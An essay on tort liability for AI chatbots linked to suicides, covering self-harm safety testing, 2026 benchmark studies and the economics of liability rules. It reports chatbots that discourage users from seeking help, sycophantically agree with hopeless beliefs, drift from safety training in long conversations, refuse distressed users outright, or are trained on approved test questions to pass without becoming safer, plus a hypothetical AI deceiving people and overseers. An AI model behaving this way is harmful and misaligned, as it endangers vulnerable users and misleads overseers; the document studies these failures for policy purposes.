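Families may want to use these changes as evidence that the earlier design was unsafe. California's Evidence Code does not let them use later precautions to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The federal rule bars such evidence for both kinds of claim. A jury in *Raine* might therefore hear about parental controls as evidence of a defect, while a jury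 in *Lyons* might not.

### How many people have these conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

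OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* still used the old one in September 2026. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same percentage would be about 1.5 million people, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the percentage has changed.

The estimate is also uncertain because, as OpenAI warned, such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change it considerably. The company's software produces false alarms, and it will miss people who only hint at what they mean.

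### How self-harm safety is tested

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot one prepared question and grade the answer. In 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after 13 clinicians had rated how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the riskiest group, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Those models are now out of date, and testing newer ones this way would still not show how they respond once the user replies.

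Researchers therefore increasingly simulate whole conversations. Some use a fixed script, which gives every chatbot the same messages but can sound unnatural. Others have a second AI model play the user and adapt to each reply. Another model usually grades the results, because few research teams could pay people to read 30,000 conversations.

Clinicians check a sample of those grades or do the rating themselves. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of the test VERA-MH, three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved. But the experts who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a difference of two or three points between chatbots may mean very little.

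The fourth method is to monitor real conversations, which only the company can do at scale. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in live use. This kind of figure is the most relevant, but OpenAI itself defined a satisfactory reply, built the software used to find unsatisfactory ones and chose what to publish.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because models tend to fail on them. GPT-5 scored 91% after the update, up from 77%. The error rate in ordinary use should be lower than the test's 9%, but measuring it would require live monitoring. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misread the score as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

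### What the tests of 2026 found

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help each time the chatbot suggested it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions compared, the newer version stopped sooner.

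However, a persistent chatbot does not necessarily give good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to get help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

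These results make the referral counts that SB 243 will require look even less informative. A company could count ten referrals from a chatbot that repeats a helpline number ten times, but only one from a chatbot that gives the number once and then asks careful questions.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, looked specifically at teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The researchers ran each scenario with and without a short set of instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. Across 22 safety criteria, the failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. (A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these are not percentages of conversations.)

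The instructions worked much better against some failures than others. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not plan everything the situation required, the reply failed 58% of the time, nearly as often as when the reasoning identified no risk (66%).

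*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and revised a separate list of criteria for each one. The median model among 25 met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of conversations, though most of those replies still offered some way to reach a person.

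The researchers work for Scale AI, in which Meta owns a large stake, and Meta's Muse Spark models ranked first, which is a reason for some caution. But a Muse Spark model also had the lowest failure rate in *SAFE-Teen* once the chatbots had the instructions about teenagers.

Unlike those two studies, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested a finished app. It ran the same prompts through teenagers' ChatGPT accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alert.

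OpenAI disputes this. It told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, and that its own, larger data showed an increase in helpline information displayed to minors. The linking delay could well explain some missing alerts, but it doesn't explain the missed referrals. OpenAI's data doesn't settle that point either, because many teenagers could still be getting no helpline message despite the increase. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which makes the group's harsh verdict a little more credible.

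### Long conversations and reasonable testing

A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. When the first message is about suicide, the model has little context that could outweigh its safety training. After several hundred messages, that context may include a long record of intimacy, role-play or agreement to continue. OpenAI acknowledges that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly mentions a helpline at first but eventually gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

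*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for companies and health organisations, describes several other causes. Training on people's ratings favours agreeable replies, so a model may agree with a user's hopeless belief. Memory can carry a harmful idea from one chat to the next. A user may also gradually lead the model to break its rules. Warning signs may be spread over several chats, so a question that seems harmless on its own would look dangerous alongside earlier messages.

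OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult later. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company did not publish the starting point, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

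None of the 2026 tests existed when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a court could not fairly expect the company to have run them. But simulating a long conversation requires no great invention, and OpenAI could have seen from its own logs that some people talked for hours. Since its public admission in August 2025, no large chatbot company can easily say that it did not know about the problem. A court could now reasonably expect a company's tests to:

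- last as long as the conversations of its heaviest users, and continue across separate chats if the chatbot has memory;
- include users who hint, refuse help or give a false reason for asking;
- examine the finished app, with its instructions, filters and alerts, as well as the model;
- cover each new version before release, since a newer model may do worse;
- record what the chatbot does after a referral.

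The published tests still fall well short of the first item. Conversations in *SAFE-Teen* had at most 20 exchanges, and nearly all the longer ones in *DistressBench* had three messages from the user. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which people tried to make one model misbehave, and they recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. Someone who uses ChatGPT four hours a day could easily exceed 40 exchanges in an evening.

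If a small research team can run 32,555 conversations, cost is a weak excuse for a large company not to test its chatbot. The studies also help claimants show that a safer design was feasible. The best model in *DistressBench* met 74.6% of the criteria for calming a crisis, while the median model met 46%. Deployers can also reduce failures, since a few paragraphs of instructions nearly halved them in *SAFE-Teen*.

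### Help, and the harm of refusing it

Some people in distress say chatbots help them. In a survey that Maples and colleagues published in 2024, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and people harmed by Replika may have stopped using it before the survey.

Heinz and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2025 from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers had built for therapy. Among 210 adults, depression symptoms fell more in those who used it for four weeks than in those on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is weak evidence of how general chatbots affect teenagers who use them alone.

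Refusing to talk can also do harm. Rein and colleagues cite earlier research that inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help, so their test gives no credit for a refusal alone. Nepal and colleagues note that people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone declined a helpline would cut off many of the people at greatest risk. Continuing to talk without recommending outside help is also risky, because the chatbots that stopped recommending it soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

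Withdrawing a chatbot that people are attached to may also hurt them. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika users grieved after a 2023 update changed how their companions behaved. This supports reducing access gradually, as Character.AI did with its time limits, but it doesn't justify leaving an unsafe product on the market.

Nobody appears to have studied real people in crisis to find out whether ending a conversation is safer than continuing it carefully, so both sides of that argument rely on plausible guesses.

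### From a test score to a death

Simulated conversations can't measure what a person does after reading a chatbot's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) says that accounts of two reported suicides, which followed weeks or months of intense chatbot use, suggest that whole conversations may contain risks that single replies do not, but do not establish causation. Neither does OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, discuss suicide with it each week. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and some may be alive because of it.

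A company could learn more by giving a safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with the rest. This could show fairly quickly whether more people contact a helpline. Deaths are much harder to study because they are rare. If 100 suicides a year would be expected among a million users, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of them would save ten lives, but chance could move the total by 20 in either direction. The company would need many millions of users in each group, and would also have to know which users had died, which it usually doesn't.

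In a lawsuit about one person, comparing an old model with a safer one on that person's messages could show that the design affected a particular reply, such as one that discouraged a boy from confiding in his mother. But the person's later messages might have been different if the earlier replies had been, so the comparison becomes less reliable as the conversation continues. The jury would still need to hear from people who knew the person to decide whether he or she would have lived.

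## Which division of liability gives developers most reason to test for safety

The company that would have to pay for better safety tests doesn't always bear the loss when those tests are missing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with drivers and pedestrians in mind. Their work helps predict how much testing a developer would pay for under each of the liability rules that courts and legislatures are considering, though it can't be used to decide whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death.

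### The lowest total cost

Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor, argued in 1970 that accident law should do justice and also minimise the combined cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and running the legal system, according to FindLaw's summary. Liability should therefore fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

Suppose that a developer can test its model for self-harm risks at one of three levels. All the numbers are invented:

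| Testing each year | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Basic (single prepared questions) | $20 million | $120 million | $140 million |
| Thorough (long simulated conversations, with repairs before release) | $60 million | $70 million | $130 million |

Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If courts valued a death at $10 million, $200 million would correspond to 20 deaths a year.

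Thorough testing is best for society because it has the lowest total of testing costs and expected harm. It costs $40 million more than basic testing and prevents a further $50 million of harm. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes this total as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm.

Callous as it may seem, a company weighs deaths against its testing budget whenever it decides that it has tested enough, and it may well leave other people's losses out of the comparison.

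### Why a share of the harm is not enough

A developer that cares only about money will consider only its own costs. If it has to pay for all the harm, its own costs equal the total, and it chooses thorough testing. If it pays for half, no testing costs it $100 million, basic testing $80 million and thorough testing $95 million, so it chooses basic testing. If it pays for a fifth, the figures are $40 million, $44 million and $74 million, so it doesn't test.

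Suppose thorough testing costs $40 million more than basic testing and prevents $50 million more harm. The extra testing then pays for itself only if the developer bears at least 80% of the harm, while basic testing pays for itself at 25%. The exact thresholds depend on these invented numbers, but the first tests usually find the worst problems cheaply, and later tests cost more and find less. As its share of liability fell, a developer would therefore cut the expensive tests first, which for self-harm are the long simulated conversations.

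The share can easily fall below 80% even if the law makes the developer liable for everything. Some families may never learn what a chatbot wrote, some live in states that still treat suicide as a superseding cause, and others cannot face years of litigation.

When injurers sometimes escape liability, the standard solution in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) is for courts to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer pays. If half the families recovered damages, doubling their awards would make thorough testing worthwhile again. But American courts award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and rarely just because a harm is hard to detect.

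### Negligence and industry custom

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was, while under negligence it must also decide how much care was enough. The economist John Brown showed in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care if the court sets that standard correctly.

If the court demands thorough testing, the developer will do it, because it then spends $60 million and owes no damages. With only basic testing, it would spend $20 million and also pay $120 million in damages.

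If the court instead accepts industry custom as the standard of care, and the custom is basic testing, the developer can spend $20 million on that testing and owe no damages. Thorough testing would cost it another $40 million without reducing its liability. The families bear the remaining $120 million of harm.

American law doesn't officially treat following industry custom as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a safeguard. In 1947 he proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. By that test, refusing to spend $40 million to prevent $50 million of harm is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies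 the same principle to AI and argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because courts require reasonable practice, not merely common practice.

A jury needs something to compare a company with, and its competitors' practices are the easiest evidence to find. Published tests make it easier to hold the company to a higher standard than those practices, because an expert witness can name a better test that the company could have run.

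The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence only requires developers to adopt well-established practices, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for better ones. Suppose someone could invent a method that costs $70 million a year and cuts the harm to $40 million, for a total of $110 million. A strictly liable developer would save $20 million a year by using it, so it has a reason to pay for the research. A developer under the negligence rule would gain nothing until courts began to require the method.

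In a related argument, Weil (2026) contends that negligence cannot cover dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing a model with such a risk can itself be careless, and he found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that the behaviour was impossible to foresee or stop. His reply works for the decision to release a model but less well for research, because a court can hardly find a company careless for failing to invent a test. Shavell also lists research and development among the things that a negligence standard handles badly.

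### The rules compared

The table shows what each level of testing would cost the developer. A "safe harbour" here means that a firm is immune from liability if it has passed a set of approved tests and fully liable if it has not.

| Rule | No testing | Basic | Thorough | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all the harm | $200m | $140m | $130m | Thorough |
| Strict liability, but only half the harm leads to payment | $100m | $80m | $95m | Basic |
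| Negligence or a safe harbour that requires thorough testing | $200m | $140m | $60m | Thorough |
| Negligence or a safe harbour that requires basic testing | $200m | $20m | $60m | Basic |
| Only the deployer is liable, and it has $30m | $0 | $20m | $60m | None |
| Immunity for everyone | $0 | $20m | $60m | None |

Strict liability for all the harm gives the developer the broadest reason to test, since it profits from any improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a negligence rule preserves the incentive better when some families never recover damages. Under that rule, a developer that tests thoroughly avoids all liability, so it saves far more than the cost of the extra harm it prevents. In the example, it will keep testing thoroughly as long as carelessness would make it pay for at least a third of the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to face paying for at least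 80%.

Negligence can also work better than strict liability on a developer that might go bankrupt. Suppose a developer has $100 million, and thorough testing costs $60 million but still leaves $70 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything whether or not it tests. Under a demanding negligence rule, it can meet the standard by spending $60 million on testing and keep the other $40 million. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about much larger harms. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage to a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion.

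The two rules differ less in real product cases than in the table. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the 1998 Restatement moved the test for design defects towards weighing risks against benefits, which resembles negligence, much like California's risk-benefit test. A developer that convinced a jury that its thoroughly tested design was worth the remaining risk would not have to pay for the last $70 million of harm.

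### Making only the deployer pay

A deployer with $30 million would lose all of it whether the year's claims against it came to $200 million or $70 million. It would therefore pay nothing extra for a better-tested model, so the developer could not charge it more for testing.

A richer deployer would pay more for a safer model if it had to bear the cost of accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this case with one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer may still invest too little in safety, because the firms bargain over fees and it captures only part of what its work saves them. In the example, a developer that could collect half of that saving in higher fees would choose basic testing, just as if it had to pay for half the harm.

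Tsoy finds similar results in a version where the developer is liable, which makes sense if the parties can shift the cost through their contracts. That reasoning does not cover a deployer that can pay for only a small part of the harm, so it matters a great deal whether the law lets a family sue the developer directly.

Preventing harm from a chatbot often takes precautions by more than one party. The developer can make the model less likely to encourage a despairing user, while the deployer may know that the user is 14. Calabresi's principle might suggest placing liability only on the firm that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, but Shavell points out that this assumes one party's precautions are enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that exempting any of the parties from liability encourages that party to invest too little in precautions.

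### Immunity and the case against product liability

A developer with complete immunity saves money by not testing, unless its customers punish it for the harm. The best-known argument that customers often do is *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), which describes how Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and how Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly. The developer in the example would choose basic testing without any lawsuit if losing customers cost it more than a quarter of the harm.

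Their other main point is that for every dollar a product liability victim receives, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. If the developer tested thoroughly and paid for the remaining $70 million of harm, and the lawyers cost another $70 million, the total, including testing, would be $200 million. That is the same as the total with no testing and no lawsuits, and more than the $140 million total if pressure from customers alone had led the developer to do basic testing. Polinsky and Shavell add that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from liability.

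This argument is serious, but it applies poorly to chatbots. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that market forces are weak when a harm is infrequent, hard to trace or concealed, and a suicide after private conversations with a chatbot is all three. Much of what the public knows about these conversations comes from the families' complaints, so customers might have had little information to act on if the law had barred the suits. Their argument also relies partly on safety regulation, and Ramakrishnan calls the current regulation of AI models "anemic".

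They also accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger to the company. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, had no ChatGPT subscription, so she could not have protested by cancelling one. A teenager who uses a homework app is the deployer's customer and may never have heard of the developer.

Their calculations also leave out fairness, as they acknowledge. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) responded in defence of product liability law. In an extract published by Cleveland State University, they object to critics who treat it as "second-rate regulation or insurance". For a bereaved parent, a lawsuit is also a way to make a company answer for what it did, a benefit the example leaves out.

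### Designing a safe harbour

A safe harbour would tell a developer in advance what it has to do, which negligence law rarely does. But developers might then run no tests beyond the approved ones. If legislators approved only basic testing, perhaps because the industry told them that nothing more was practical, they would write the industry's custom into law and leave families to bear $120 million of harm.

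Even good tests go out of date, and GPT-4o's results show that a test built on single questions can miss a lot. Developers could also train their models on the approved questions and pass without making them much safer for real users.

Legislators could reduce these problems by having independent testers write new, secret test conversations each year and by ending a firm's protection when it learns of a serious failure and does nothing. They could also treat passing the tests as strong evidence of care instead of a complete defence, so that a company would have some protection but a family could still show that the tests had missed an obvious danger.

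The United States made a related bargain with the nuclear industry in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act limited operators' liability and required them to insure up to that limit, and operators also had to follow detailed safety regulations. Weil rejects this model for advanced AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. His objection is weaker for self-harm, where researchers already have useful tests. But they don't yet agree on how persistently a chatbot should recommend help, so a legislature would have trouble setting a pass mark.

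### The user's own care

Users and their families can also prevent some harm, for example by linking a child's account to a parent's. In Shavell's model, strict liability alone gives victims no reason to be careful, because the injurer pays for all their losses. Adding a defence based on the victim's own carelessness gives them a reason. Negligence does too, because victims bear the loss whenever the injurer was careful enough. Brown showed that either negligence or strict liability with this defence can lead both sides to take the right amount of care.

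Although the model suits a pedestrian choosing where to cross the road, it doesn't suit a person in a suicidal crisis, who is not comparing possible damages and whom no award could compensate afterwards. Parents also seem very unlikely to supervise a child less because they could sue over the child's death.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that consumers in general are "systematically undeterrable" when AI causes physical harm. One reason is that health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. Logue therefore proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI, regardless of fault, under a federal scheme like workers' compensation. Plaintiffs in a case like *Raine* would not have to prove carelessness under such a scheme, but someone would still have to decide whether the suicide arose from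 the use of a chatbot.

Comparative fault is meant to make users more careful. It may have little effect on users in crisis, but it can greatly weaken developers' reason to test thoroughly. If juries regularly assigned 30% of the fault to the user, a strictly liable developer would pay a total of $104 million with basic testing and $109 million with thorough testing, so it would choose basic testing.

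Reducing damages for user or parental fault is easier to justify when an adult who was not in crisis deliberately disabled a safeguard, or when a parent ignored a clear alert. Such reductions also weaken the incentive to test much less if liability requires negligence, because the developer in the example would still test thoroughly if juries assigned users 30% or even 60% of the fault.

### Over-cautious answers and benefits nobody pays for

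A developer may have to pay damages when an answer contributes to a death, but seldom when a refusal does. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would therefore lead developers to make their models "clam up" too often, for example when a user asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine.

Suppose the developer could make its chatbot refuse all conversations about distress. Doing so would cost $10 million and cut the harm that families can sue over to $90 million. It would also do $80 million of harm to people who lose a source of support and have no legal claim. The total cost would be $180 million, far worse than with thorough testing, but a strictly liable developer would pay only $100 million and would choose to refuse. A court applying negligence could avoid this result by treating a blanket refusal as careless. A court that treated refusal as the cautious option would make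 the problem worse.

The risk of losing customers gives developers some reason not to rely on refusals, because people tend to leave a chatbot that won't talk to them. If refusals cost the developer another $40 million in lost subscriptions, it would go back to thorough testing. Courts could also treat a chatbot that abandons a person in crisis as defective, though there is little evidence on how often refusals do harm.

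A related objection is that strict liability can lead a developer to close a service that benefits society, because the developer can't charge for all of the benefits. Suppose that the chatbot earns $100 million a year and gives its users a further $50 million of benefits beyond what they pay. It is then worth $150 million to society, more than the $130 million it costs with thorough testing. A strictly liable developer would pay the full $130 million, which is more than it earns, and so would close the service. Under demanding negligence it would pay only $60 million and stay open.

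Without the extra $50 million of benefits, the chatbot would cost society more than it was worth. It should then be shut down, which would happen under strict liability but not under negligence. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels. The better rule therefore depends partly on the size of the benefits that no one is charged for, and estimates of these for companion chatbots would be very rough.

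Weil proposes that the government subsidise the benefits directly instead of excusing companies from paying for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy might keep a developer in business but would not change how its model answers a particular question, since the developer would still pay for harmful answers and gain nothing from helpful ones. He seems right about individual answers, but Weil's solution works better for the decision whether to offer the service at all.

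Ramakrishnan also suggests a compromise that would help families without making developers pay for every bad outcome. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by actively encouraging a user to die by suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. A family would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, which matters because many of the best experts used to work for the large AI companies or depend on them for access. The inference would not apply if a user truthfully said he was a lawyer researching AI liability, received factual information and later used it to harm himself.

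*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes blanket strict liability. But a court that inferred carelessness from every harmful reply would come close to imposing it, so the compromise depends on judges treating few harmful replies as clear malfunctions.

### Test records and secret settlements

Both sides in *Raine* rely on OpenAI's tests. In its answer, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before its release, while the Raines cite the later, worse results. A company that expects its test results to be used in court may choose tests it is likely to pass and avoid writing down what it suspects.

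In the simplest theory, strict liability gives a company no reason to avoid learning about a risk. It will pay for the harm whether or not it knew, so it might as well find the problem and fix it. Ramakrishnan explains why this is too optimistic. Test records can help a family prove causation, and evidence that the company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages under either strict liability or negligence. Under negligence, the same records may at least show that the company was careful.

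A small increase in awards could change the developer's decision. If thorough testing produced records that raised the average award by a fifth, a strictly liable developer would pay a total of $144 million with thorough testing and $140 million with basic testing, so it would choose basic testing and learn less.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. Developers would then also pay for failing to look for harm. This would work best if the evaluators chose their own tests, because a company that chooses both the evaluators and the tests can still produce a flattering record. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change to liability law can fully solve the problem, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is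 hurt.

Secret settlements similarly limit what everyone else can learn. Character Technologies and Google know what they agreed to pay Megan Garcia, so the settlement can influence their decisions, but their competitors can't learn from the amount or from evidence that stays confidential. Secrecy also protects a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage often deters companies more than the money they pay.

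Banning all confidential settlements could hurt families who want privacy or need money soon. A better rule would let the parties keep the amount and the user's messages private, but not evidence of a continuing danger to other users. Forced arbitration also keeps evidence out of public view. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with large-scale AI risks, would ban it in suits against developers of the most advanced models. The bill would also make those developers strictly liable and cancel contracts that force other firms to cover that liability.

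### What insurance changes

Insurance can preserve or remove a developer's reason to test, depending on whether the insurer can check the testing. If it can, it will charge about $200 million a year for an untested model, $120 million after basic testing and $70 million after thorough testing. The developer then faces the same choice as if it paid for the harm itself. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge every developer the same premium, and a fully insured developer gains nothing by testing. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss. A developer that had to bear half the loss would choose basic testing.

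Compulsory insurance could change incentives most for the deployer with $30 million. Its premium would depend on which model it used, so it would then have a reason to pay for a well-tested one. Weil has proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a talk announced by Harvard College (2026) shows that they remain part of his framework. A developer could not deploy a system if it could neither find affordable insurance nor set aside enough money of its own.

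*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate a company only as far as the company is liable. An insurer has no reason to ask about harms that nobody will have to pay for, so immunity would also remove insurers' oversight. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the opposite concern that strict liability could make users worse off if it raised the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

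Insurers may also refuse to cover harm caused by AI. An exclusion might even improve safety at a rich developer, since the developer would bear the whole loss. A small deployer would again have only its $30 million in assets and no reason to buy a better model. Insurers will probably find the risk easier to price once there are verdicts to learn from.

### Small and open developers

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The example supports part of Frazier's concern. Testing a model costs roughly the same whether it has a million users or 20 million. For a developer with a twentieth of the users, the expected harm would be $10 million without testing, $6 million with basic testing and $3.5 million with thorough testing.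 Spending $20 million on basic testing to prevent $4 million of harm makes no sense for the developer or for society.

Strict liability would not force this developer to buy the expensive tests, but the developer would have to pay for $10 million of harm, which might ruin it. Exempting small developers would keep them in business but leave the families with that loss. Making tests cheaper would be better. If researchers published a good set of simulated conversations that a small firm could run for $1 million, basic testing would reduce the developer's total cost to $7 million. A government could pay for such tests once and let every developer use them.

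The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* adds that courts may treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which could discourage products that are safer overall. This would most hurt a small developer with an unusual but safer design. Judges could reduce the problem by comparing a new chatbot with what people would otherwise use, which might be an older, less safe chatbot.

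Ramakrishnan observes that when developers publish their models' weights, a victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, whereas a company that runs its own model can keep records. Strict liability could therefore make publishing weights more attractive, even though it is the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a court could at least decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. Tracing the model should be easier in most self-harm cases, because the user's phone will usually show which app they used and the deployer should know which model it ran.

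### From self-harm to wider alignment work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems far more capable than a companion chatbot. Lawsuits over self-harm could lead developers to fund some of this research, but a developer trying to reduce those claims will fund a project only to the extent that it helps reduce them.

Age checks, helpline banners and alerts to parents make a chatbot safer, but they have little wider use because they don't change what the model tends to do. Work on sycophancy is more promising, since a model that agrees with a user's delusion may also approve an engineer's faulty design, and a method that reduces the first tendency could well reduce the second. Tests of long conversations may also help researchers who study AI agents, since an agent that works for hours can drift from its instructions too.

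The lawsuits could also change who has influence inside a company. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence standard, a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that better testing and safeguards will protect them in court. A safety team that has won the power to delay a launch because of self-harm test results might later use that power because of a different danger.

But a company can reduce self-harm claims without getting better at controlling its models. It could train a model on thousands of conversations about distress until the model handled them well, while its behavior elsewhere stayed the same. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary harms may do little about catastrophic ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that liability could lead companies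 to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while leaving the larger danger in place.

His remedy is to award punitive damages when a small harm reveals a much larger risk. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, which causes them $10 million of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, so each person would receive an extra $20 million. The developer would then have paid for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never have covered.

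Weil's proposal to increase damages to reflect the risk of a catastrophe would be hard to apply to a suicide. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to die has failed badly, but that reveals little about whether another system would deceive its overseers or help someone build a weapon. A jury in *Raine* would have almost no evidence for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Weil wants the size of the award to depend on how closely the risk of self-harm is connected to the risk of catastrophe, so most self-harm cases would probably justify only a small increase.

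Very large claims could make developers more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing ruin from one disaster might release something riskier because it would have little left to lose. The self-harm suits filed so far are unlikely to put OpenAI in that position, but a few verdicts could put a smaller company there.

Liability also gives developers only limited reason to fund safety research that benefits their competitors. A developer that discovers a general method for keeping AI systems under control will bear the whole cost of the research, while its competitors may be able to copy the result. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government spending for this kind of work, since holding a company liable for harm its own chatbot caused does not make competitors share that cost.
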